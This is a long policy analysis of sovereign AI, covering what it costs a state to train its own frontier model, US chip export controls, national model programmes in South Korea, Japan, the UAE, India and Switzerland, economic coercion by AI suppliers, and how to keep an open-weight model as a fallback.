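Computing makes up about two-thirds of this total and staff a little over a quarter. Both shares are within the ranges Woodward and Rogoyski cite for frontier developers, where hardware takes half to two-thirds of the cost and research staff a quarter to a half. A government could pay less than $500,000 per person, but it would be competing with frontier companies for the same people.

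Preparing training data can take more work than money. SK Telecom trained its own software to read Korean PDFs, because ordinary tools garble columns and tables, and used other models to rewrite web pages into cleaner training text. For its second model, it collected about 16 trillion tokens, roughly twice what its budget allowed it to train on, and much of the effort went into choosing which half to keep.

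The rental price of a chip includes electricity, but a state that owns its chips pays for it separately. 20,000 chips draw about 30 megawatts, based on the power needs that Woodward and Rogoyski report for large clusters, so the 145-day run would use around 100 gigawatt-hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs only $10 million, though European industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as American. Getting the grid connection is harder, since it can take years.

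Few governments have set aside this much for a single model. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund started in April 2026 with £500 million (about $675 million) to be shared among many companies. It typically invests £1 million to £10 million in each and offers up to 1 million chip-hours, about a seventieth of what the 10^26 run needs.

The budget also covers only one model. SK Telecom published its second about eight months after its first, and a state that stops after one will soon be running an old model. The cost of the next one depends on whether money or knowledge is the main barrier to reaching the frontier, and the best evidence conflicts.

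### Whether the barrier is money or know-how

One view is that the barrier to training a frontier model is its cost, which is rising fast. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a single large run will cost over $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies now build data centres that draw a gigawatt, and each costs nearly $40 billion.

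Starting from $140 million, the choice of growth rate matters more than almost anything else in the budget.

| Yearly growth in the cost of the final run | First model | Second | Third | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140 million | $140 million | $140 million | $420 million |
| 2.4 times | $140 million | $336 million | $806 million | $1.3 billion |
| 3.5 times | $140 million | $490 million | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion |

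If the other items keep the same proportion to the final run, a three-model programme costs about $2.2 billion in the first case, $6.8 billion in the second and $12.4 billion in the third.

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that fit the first row better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan and a colleague, Sam McCandlish, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan said better algorithms had driven the growth in ability more than bigger runs had. He thought a developer might stay at the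 frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run.

"Most" allows exceptions, and one reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. According to the same discussion, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, so the usual final run was smaller still.

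The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI is an outsider estimating figures that companies don't publish, and McCandlish says people tend to overestimate the computing behind Anthropic's models, so the cost of a final training run may have grown more slowly recently than the trend implies. But total spending has kept growing. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use so much of it. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion, enough to pay for more than 450 runs at $140 million each.

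Several governments could have paid for a frontier training run by now, so the price is probably not the main obstacle. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since early 2024 and has no frontier model of its own. It presumably lacks the knowledge of which data to use, in what order, and with which training methods. Developers gain that knowledge through experiments, most of which fail.

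Companies guard the results. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

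#### What this means for a state that can buy only chips

Frontier runs cost less than people thought, but that is probably discouraging for a state with money and no experience. Runs are cheap for Anthropic because its methods are good, and a state with worse methods has to use more chips to make up the difference.

The size of that difference depends on how fast methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress halves the operations needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. A state whose methods are m months out of date needs 2^(m/8) times as many operations to match the leaders. A state one year behind needs 2.8 times as many, which raises the cost of the $140 million run to about $400 million. A state two years behind needs 8 times as many, which raises it to $1.1 billion. If progress has since sped up, as Kaplan's account suggests,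 and the halving now takes four months, those costs rise to $1.1 billion and $9 billion. Past some point, extra chips may not help at all, because certain abilities come from kinds of training that the state hasn't learned to do.

Small programmes may also be held back by discarding good ideas that show almost no gain in the small experiments they can afford. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. In his invented example, the mixture-of-experts design saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25.

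Still, a lot of know-how is public. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights, again with 33 billion active, which the company planned to train in about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The model was trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than A.X K1, and by the formula needed about 15 per cent fewer operations. Yet it scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The company credits much of the improvement to better data. It also adopted a method for handling long documents from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and based part of the design on findings published by the makers of Kimi.

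SK Telecom's second model therefore supports Kaplan's point about algorithms, at a fiftieth of the scale. It also shows that South Korea depends on methods published by Chinese companies, which would not appear in an inventory of chips and contracts. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing, South Korea would lose a source of methods as well as weights.

This is a reason for a government to spend on people before chips and to keep its first training runs moderate in size. A first model is valuable partly as practice for the team that will build the second, and most of the value of that practice is lost if the team breaks up in between. A beginner's mistake also costs far less on 500 chips than on 20,000.

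### The chips a home-trained model still needs

A country that trains its own model still depends on a foreign supplier for the chips. The American government tightened its control over chip exports with a Commerce Department rule filed on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that someone there will pass them on to China. The department's press release, BIS (2026), doesn't mention the five countries and describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing controls by renting chips in third countries.

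The exemptions are the part of the rule that matters most for sovereign AI. A buyer with its headquarters in the United States doesn't need the new licence, though the exporter must report the sale. An American cloud company can keep filling its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian ministry that wants the same chips for a national model has to apply to Washington. Whatever its purpose, the rule makes it quicker for a country to rely on an American cloud company than to buy chips for its own model.

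A second part of the rule applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence for chips if it knows that the data centre will provide computing equivalent to more than roughly 760 H200s to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. If a national computing centre rents out idle chips between training runs, a large Chinese customer could now put the centre's next chip delivery at risk. The control also covers later changes of use, so a centre can't avoid it by signing up the customer after the chips arrive.

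The same rule formally deleted most of the diffusion rule, including its export category for model weights. That makes it a little easier for an American company to install a closed model abroad, but the US government could still block a particular model with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

Export controls affect a domestic programme's timetable more than its first training run, because chips already installed keep working. How much the controls matter later depends on whether each new model needs a larger run. If each run has to be 3.5 times larger than the last and take the same time, a programme that starts with 20,000 chips of one type needs 70,000 in the second year and 245,000 in the third, all under licence. If a skilled team can keep improving its models with runs of the same size, it could train several on its first 20,000 chips.

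### What national programmes have built

CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects to train models from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. That is a third of the roughly 63 model projects in its index, though its August summary puts the share at about 40 per cent. Most of the others adapt models trained by someone else. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3, and CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models are far behind the frontier.

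Applying the training formula to some of the better-known models gives a rough idea of how much their training costs differ. The estimates assume that every chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, so they can be compared with each other but not with what developers actually paid.

| Model | Country and year | Active weights | Tokens | Operations | Final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
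| Falcon 180B | UAE, 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | $5.3 million |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Japan, 2024 | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | $3.0 million |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland, 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | $8.8 million |
| A.X K1 | South Korea, 2025 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| A.X K2 | South Korea, 2026 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | $2.3 million |

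The largest of these runs was a sixteenth the size of the 10^26 run, so none of these countries has yet tested whether a state can reach the frontier by spending enough money.

#### South Korea's competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete and required each to develop a model of its own. The teams soon disagreed over what that meant. Around the new year, the head of another Korean company accused Upstage, one of the five, of deriving its model from one made by China's Zhipu AI. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts, and its accuser apologised. Naver, another of the five, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in the part of its model that interprets images, and defended them as a standard component. The ministry eliminated Naver in January 2026 for failing the originality test.

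The ministry tested whether a team had started from random weights and trained them itself. This is fairly easy to check, but it measures only one kind of independence. SK Telecom passed, although it took most of the English web text for A.X K2 from a collection published by Nvidia and used other developers' open models to help generate its synthetic data. Naver failed because it used foreign weights, although nobody abroad could have taken them back. If the aim is to keep a service running during a cut-off, there was little reason to exclude Naver. The rule makes more sense if the aim is to have Koreans who know how to train every part of a model.

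The second round ended in August 2026. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry kept those three teams and dropped Motif Technologies, a start-up that had joined later, despite its strong results on international benchmarks. Motif asked for the detailed scores, and the other teams agreed to release them. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) gives the full set.

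| Team | Benchmarks (out of 40) | Experts (out of 35) | Users (out of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif lost because of how the ministry weighted each part of the score. If benchmarks had counted for about 55 per cent of the total instead of 40, with the rest divided in the same proportions, Motif would have overtaken LG. The ministry says it agreed the method with the teams beforehand and that none objected to the final version. There is a reasonable case for counting users heavily, since a developer can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and a national model that people dislike won't reduce anyone's dependence. But a government that mainly wants to catch up with the frontier would have had a good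 reason to keep Motif.

The remaining teams disagree about what to do next. LG's research chief argues that small models can't close the gap and that LG has to build much larger ones (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). Upstage wants to offer its model to the public through Daum, a popular web portal. The government has promised all three teams more B200 chips (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). It plans to choose the final two teams at the end of 2026 (헤럴드경제, 2026, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’*).

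#### Japan and the United Arab Emirates

By CNAS's count, Japan and the UAE account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government investment in sovereign AI, but that money is for much more than models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's aim as a targeted fallback, with domestic models and computing for selected uses. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-3 172B from scratch and published it in December 2024. Training it took about as many operations as training A.X K1, despite using only a fifth as many tokens, because LLM-jp-3 used all of its weights for every token.

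The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, developed Falcon, the UAE's best-known model. Joshi wrongly credits it to the technology group G42. The institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, and the model was briefly among the strongest open-weight models in the world. The institute then moved to smaller models, and the largest in its Falcon 3 family of December 2024 had 10 billion weights. This may well have been sensible, since small models are cheap to run and meet many customers' needs. But it means that one of the richest sovereign AI programmes did not keep its place among the leading developers of open models.

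#### India and Switzerland

India and Switzerland have mostly avoided that contest and looked for work that foreign models do badly or can't safely do. Sarvam, an Indian company with government support, builds models for all 22 of India's official languages. Joshi reports that schools and health services are starting to use them, and that rural patients can get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. Joshi doesn't say how many people do so or compare Sarvam's advice with a foreign model's, so the use is plausible but its benefit isn't established.

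In Switzerland, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. The canton of Ticino then fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and according to CNAS it did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino couldn't easily send such documents to an American service, so a frontier model behind an API was not a real alternative. But Llama Scout dates from April 2025 and was not among the strongest open-weight models even then. The comparison justifies using a local model for this job but doesn't establish that the canton needed a Swiss one, because a better foreign open-weight model on the same machines would have kept the documents just as private.

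#### Mistral

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is the main example of a commercial model developer outside the two producer states. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by the chip-equipment maker ASML. Three months later it published Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, 41 billion of them active. It trained the model from scratch on 3,000 H200s. Other governments have built on Mistral's weights.

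A company like Mistral has to keep making models that customers will pay for, a test that a grant-funded laboratory can avoid. It also spares taxpayers most of the cost. But the state has less control over it. Mistral depends on Nvidia's chips like other AI companies, its owners' aims may differ from the French government's, and a foreign company could try to buy it, as Google bought DeepMind.

### Signs that a programme is failing

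The clearest early sign that a national model programme will fall behind is that nobody has paid for a second model. A government can announce one model, publish it and claim success before anyone notices that it is out of date. The team's experience starts to help with the second model, so the government should fund that model before the first training run ends. South Korea meets this standard so far. Buying chips is not enough to meet it if a government has no plan for its researchers after the launch.

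Another reason for doubt is that makers choose their own benchmarks. In its report on A.X K2, SK Telecom compares the model with open-weight models and highlights its lead in mathematics, Korean and a test of customer service in telecommunications. The company didn't control the ministry's assessment, where the benchmark score combined a Korean government test with an international index compiled by Artificial Analysis. SK Telecom came first on the Korean test, but its scores imply only 8.8 points for the international index, compared with Motif's 11.9. Neither result is wrong, but a minister who saw only the benchmarks the company chose would get too favourable a picture. An outside body should choose the tests before training ends and include the best closed models in the comparison, since the country would otherwise buy those.

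A model can also do well on every test and still have no users. Downloads are a poor measure, because people can download a model for free and never run it. Use by officials whose ministry told them to isn't much better. Use is more convincing when people could have chosen a foreign model but keep using the domestic one, or when they use it for work, like Ticino's translations, that they wouldn't trust to a foreign service. If a programme can't identify such users within a year or so of its first release, the government should ask whether its team could do more good by improving an existing open-weight model.

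## Weighing the economic gains of building against those of buying

Even a national model that works well is worth its cost only if the country would be poorer without it. A country whose firms use foreign frontier models every day could still be worse off because it doesn't make them. It might lose profits and tax revenue, pay too much once switching suppliers becomes difficult, fail to develop skills and related industries, or grow more slowly because its firms get the best models late.

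### Profits, tax and skills

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue that most countries will take part in the AI economy, but on terms set by the United States or China. They expect most of the value from these countries' data and AI use to go to companies elsewhere. They don't estimate the amount, but rough arithmetic suggests that profits alone are a weak reason to build.

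Suppose a country with a national income of €1 trillion spends €5 billion a year on foreign AI, and the suppliers keep a fifth of that as profit. The country misses out on €1 billion of profit a year and, at a tax rate of 25 per cent, €250 million of tax. If AI adds €10 billion a year to national income after the fees, buying is still a very good deal. A year's lost tax would cover less than half of the $740 million that one large home-trained model might cost, and much of the training budget would go abroad anyway, to pay for chips. Frontier developers also spend so heavily on computing and research that they may not yet have much profit to tax.

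Prices matter much more. If the suppliers tripled their fees to €15 billion, the extra €10 billion would wipe out the country's whole gain.

The loss of skills is harder to measure. Chatham House describes how, after Google bought DeepMind for around $500 million in 2014, a steady stream of British AI specialists moved to the United States or left universities for industry. Britain kept many of the jobs because DeepMind's headquarters stayed in London, but it lost the profits and any say over what the laboratory worked on. This is a good argument for keeping skilled people and perhaps for blocking some takeovers. It is a weaker argument for building a national frontier model, because engineers also learn a lot by adapting and testing other people's models. Chatham House also warns that too much emphasis on research can get in the way of putting AI to use.

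### The gains from using AI now

CSET argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute, which calls AI isolationism a mistake, leans toward the same view. CSET makes its claim cautiously, does not estimate the gain, and lists the economic costs of sovereign AI among the subjects that need more study.

The claim has some historical support. García-Herrero and Dutta cite Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which argues that a country's long-run power depends more on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology than on who invented it. In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained so many ordinary engineers to use new machinery.

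Building AI and using it aren't closely linked today either. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore used generative AI, compared with 28 per cent in the United States. Neither of the two leaders makes a frontier model. These figures count users, not economic gains, so they don't show that the Emirates' economy has benefited more than America's. But they make it hard to argue that a country has to build frontier AI before its people will use it.

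A home-trained model may also do little to remove the obstacles to adoption. Chatham House gives the example of Indonesia, where gaps in skills, literacy and internet access limit the use of AI despite a population of more than 280 million and a large digital economy. Spending on training teachers and connecting villages to the internet would probably increase adoption there more than a new model would.

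Using AI models may also generate more business than making them. The World Economic Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, forecasts that yearly investment in AI applications and services could reach $1.5 trillion by 2030, compared with at least $300 billion for the underlying models. It also expects AI to free up about 8 per cent of public-sector budgets by then. However, both organisations favour partnership over ownership, and investment isn't the same as profit. A local firm that builds a medical application on an American model could lose most of its earnings to the model's supplier if the price rises. How much it keeps depends on what other models it could use.

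### Where a supplier's power comes from

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formal account of this kind of power. A dominant state threatens to cut a foreign firm off from something it needs unless the firm pays or makes some concession. If V is what the firm earns with the supply, V° is what it would earn with its next best option, and T is the cost of meeting the demand, the firm agrees only if

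V − T ≥ V°

The most that anyone can demand is therefore

T = V − V°

A better substitute raises V° and so lowers the highest possible demand, even if the firm never switches to it. The price of the supply and the size of the supplier don't enter the formula separately. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) similarly traces power to how easily countries can replace one another's supplies, and finds that trade imbalances explain almost none of it. A government worried about coercion therefore learns little about its exposure from how much it spends on AI.

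The electricity operator's next-day demand forecast illustrates the formula. Suppose the best American model saves the operator €20 million a year compared with forecasting by hand and costs €4 million, for a net gain of €16 million. A rival American model has a net gain of €15 million. An older open-weight model run on the operator's own machines saves €14 million and costs €3 million, for a net gain of €11 million.

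| Alternatives the operator has ready | Most the American company could extract in a year | Most the US government could extract in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None, so it would forecast by hand | €16 million | €16 million |
| Rival American model | €1 million | €16 million |
| Open-weight model on its own machines | €5 million | €5 million |
| Both | €1 million | €5 million |

Competition between American companies protects the operator well from high prices, but it does nothing to limit the US government's power over the operator. The open-weight model is worse than either American model, but it removes more than two-thirds of that power.

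Lock-in increases a supplier's power by making the buyer's next best option worse. García-Herrero and Dutta point out that by the time a government notices its dependence, the supplier's AI is often already built into its software, contracts and purchasing systems. If adapting its software to the rival model would cost the operator €6 million, the American company could charge up to €7 million more in the first year, instead of €1 million. Low prices today offer little reassurance, because Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant state can benefit from subsidising its exports so that other countries never develop alternatives.

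#### Why a small alternative can matter a lot

Power rises steeply as one state gets close to controlling the whole supply of something. If it controls a share ω of a country's foreign supply and withdraws it, the effective price of that foreign supply rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier with another. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for most other goods and services. Putting these values into the formula gives the following results.

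| Share controlled by one state | Price rise if suppliers are hard to replace (σ = 1.78) | Price rise if they are easy to replace (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 367 times | 2.5 times |

Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with a 10 per cent share of finance would let a small or medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure from the United States and its allies. They don't estimate σ for AI models, and it must vary by task. Programmers can change models within a week, so their σ is high. A hospital that has to repeat its safety tests for each new model has a lower σ, closer to that of finance.

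This argument for a cheap substitute is weakened by the fact that many alternatives get better as more people use them, an effect Clayton and colleagues include in their theory. A payment system with no users is nearly worthless, and so is one that a country starts to build only after it has been cut off. An idle AI model keeps its weights, but the people who know how to run it move on and the software around it changes. The operator would have a better V° if it used the substitute for some real work.

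In the simplest version of the theory, each country does best by leaving the dominant supplier completely, but when they all do so, they all end up poorer than they would have been in a world without coercion. That result depends on the extreme assumption that the dominant state takes all of a customer's gains above its next best option. When suppliers compete and rarely use their full power, customers keep much of those gains, and leaving altogether is a mistake.

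### What an older model costs

A country's best substitute for the leading models will usually be some months behind them. METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the horizon of the leading public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model nine months behind has missed 2.5 doublings (9 ÷ 3.6), so its horizon is a little under 5 hours (27 ÷ 2^2.5).

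| Months behind | Times shorter | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 9 | 5.7 | 4.8 hours |
| 12 | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 18 | 32 | 50 minutes |

The ratios are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would put the nine-month ratio between about 4.8 and 6.9. But a plausible error in the human times could make the hours wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

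The gap could also widen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) relays a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month doubling time presumably already reflects some of that speed-up. If it halved from here, a model nine months behind would be limited to tasks 1/32 as long as those the leading models could do.

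#### Where the lag matters

The lag matters most when a model has to work for a long time without help and the user is competing with someone who has a better one. Examples include rewriting a large software system, searching for security flaws before attackers find them, and some kinds of research. A company that exports software would soon notice if it could give its model only half a day's work at a time while its American competitors could give theirs three days' work.

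When people work alongside the model, the difference may be smaller. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A firm limited to the older model would need 1.8 times as much expert time for the same result, which is a serious handicap but much less than 5.7 times. The study was a pilot with a single task that suits AI unusually well.

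An older model is often good enough for short, routine work, such as sorting letters, translating forms or suggesting a likely fault from an hour of logs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that those that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model that copes with very short jobs will therefore probably cope with half-hour ones, but the gap between 5 hours and 27 is real. Public services also need a success rate much higher than 50 per cent, so the operator should check an older model's error rate on its own tasks instead of relying on the time horizon.

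Having the newest model may also make less difference to work that depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A ministry without the best model is therefore not yet missing a replacement for its policy advisers, though it may be missing a faster way to check their calculations.

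### What nationalising oil did and didn't transfer

Oil-producing countries faced a similar choice in the twentieth century, when foreign companies pumped and sold their main resource. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares the companies now selling sovereign AI with the British and American oil companies in the Middle East. For decades those companies held concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to a territory's oil. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes by proposing elaborate formulas for the government's royalties, and the two sides then argued about the formula while the company kept control of the oil. A government that bargains with an AI supplier only over discounts and promised investment may likewise leave the supplier in control.

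Nationalising an industry didn't by itself end dependence on foreign companies. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, but the British company withdrew its technicians and a boycott kept most Iranian oil off the market. After a coup in 1953, a consortium of foreign companies ran the fields for the state company that formally owned them. Yew and colleagues explain that nationalised producers often stayed dependent because local workers had learned to operate the foreign companies' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad. British training programmes were meant to make workers more productive, not to produce experts who could run the industry.

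Saudi Arabia did better by moving more slowly. It bought the American-owned company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980 and kept many of its foreign staff while Saudis rose through the management. Aramco later began scoring its suppliers on how many Saudis they trained, how much research they did in the country and how much they paid in Saudi salaries. Saudis gained control as they learned to run the company and choose its technology, which took much longer than buying the shares.

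Yew and colleagues suggest a similar test for AI, based on whether a supplier's training teaches skills that work with other companies' products. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but businesses need a licence to use it in a live service. Licences start at $4,500 per chip per year, or $4.5 million a year for a centre with 1,000 chips. A country whose developers know only NeMo may be unable to leave Nvidia, even if it owns its data centre.

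The comparison has limits, which Yew and colleagues partly acknowledge. Oil-producing countries owned a resource everyone wanted, so the companies had to come to them. Most dependent states buy AI, so taking over a local data centre gives them much less power than taking over an oil field. A nationalised model also falls further behind every month unless its new owner can train a better one, whereas oil doesn't go out of date. This makes skilled people even more important in AI than they were in oil.

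### Which functions justify paying more

Domestic control of a function is worth paying for when it prevents more loss than it causes. In the demand forecast example, the operator has three choices. It can rely entirely on the American model, keep the open-weight model ready as a standby for €1 million a year, or use the open-weight model all the time. Let q be the chance in any year that someone withdraws the American model or uses the full power it gives them. If the standby works at once, the operator's average yearly gains, in millions of euros, are:

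- American model alone: 16 − 16q
- American model with a standby: 15 − 5q
- Open-weight model all the time: 11

The standby is worth having if 11q is more than 1, which means q is above about 9 per cent. Giving up the American model makes sense only if q is above 80 per cent. For most functions, then, a country should use the best model and pay for a standby. García-Herrero and Dutta also argue for a minimal fallback that makes dependence reversible.

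Full-time domestic control makes sense when the older model does the job almost as well. If the open-weight model's net gain were €15.5 million instead of €11 million, using it all the time would be worth more than using the American model alone once q passed about 3 per cent. It would also be worth more than the American model with a standby at any q, because that arrangement could never yield more than €15 million. A government can sort its functions by how much it would lose by switching and how much it loses each year by using an older model.

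| Function | Loss if the supplier withdraws | Cost of a nine-month lag | What to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | High | Low, if the older model passes tests on past faults | An open-weight model on domestic machines |
| Next-day demand forecast | Moderate | Moderate | The best foreign model and a standby |
| Maintaining the balancing software | Low | Moderate | The best foreign model |
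| National cyber defence | High | High | The best foreign model, a standby and firm promises of access |
| Translating confidential documents | Low | Low | A model on domestic machines, for secrecy |

None of these rows requires a model trained at home. To justify one on economic grounds, a government has to find functions that no available open-weight model does well enough, perhaps because they involve a neglected language or because investigators need to inspect the training data. It also has to find many of them. If a $740 million model stays useful for two years and is worth $5 million a year more than the best open-weight model in each function, it has to serve 74 functions to recover its cost.

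## Keeping an open-weight model as a fallback

An operator that has only downloaded an open-weight model doesn't know whether that model could take over on the day the main model becomes unavailable. Preparing a fallback takes six steps.

1. Choose a model that does the job well enough.
2. Store its weights and the software that runs it.
3. Secure the hardware.
4. Adapt the model to the task.
5. Run it in parallel with the main model.
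6. Rehearse the switch on a schedule.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend an open-weight fallback in addition to two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states. They want the weights stored locally, because a company that hosts an open-weight model can cut off a customer as easily as the developer of a closed one can. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs the country's national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

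### Choosing a model

The electricity operator should look for the smallest model that passes its tests on past faults, since a bigger one needs more hardware. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one candidate, Beam, which the American start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The Chinese model K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion for each token, according to its developer's description, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI), so it needs about 4.5 times as much computation per token as Beam. The operator has to check either model for hidden behaviour.

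A ministry that wants one fallback for many kinds of work might need a model as capable as K3. When Moonshot published the weights in July 2026, it compared K3 with the leading closed models on nine coding benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on three and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on seven. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, one of which was its own. It notes that Fable 5 dropped into a fallback mode on 35 per cent of the tasks in one of the three benchmarks it lost, which may have lowered its score.

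K3 did worse in the joint British and American evaluation NIST published that month, which covered only cyber skills. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks. GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, scored 24 per cent. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choosing, which the best closed models managed on an average of 20 tasks. In the 32-step attack on a simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

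The testers called these results preliminary. K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. K3's single complete success there suggests that it could attack small, badly defended networks, but not that it could defeat a competent security team.

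Open-weight models had been catching up before K3. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that their lag behind closed models on cyber tasks shrank during the year. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the open-weight developers, but the finding is the institute's.

By December 2026, K3 was probably about six months behind the best closed models on general work and further behind on cyber tasks. In July it roughly matched models that American companies had released in June, and those companies have released stronger ones since. At the rate of progress METR has measured, a six-month lag means K3 can handle tasks about a third as long as those the best closed models can handle.

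### Storing the weights and software

Storage is the easiest step. K3's files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and fit on a single hard drive. Downloading them over a one-gigabit connection could take about three and a half hours. The operator should download them long before any emergency and keep copies in at least two places, because the website that distributes them could close or remove them.

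The weights are useless without software that can run them on the operator's particular chips. In July, a user posted on Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, about trying to run K3 on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. The first program, vLLM, had a fault that put about 130 gigabytes of weights on each chip instead of the expected 98, which left too little memory for the model to work. A second program, SGLang, worked after the user fixed two set-up problems. The operator should store the exact version of everything that worked, including drivers and settings, along with the licence.

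### The hardware for Kimi K3

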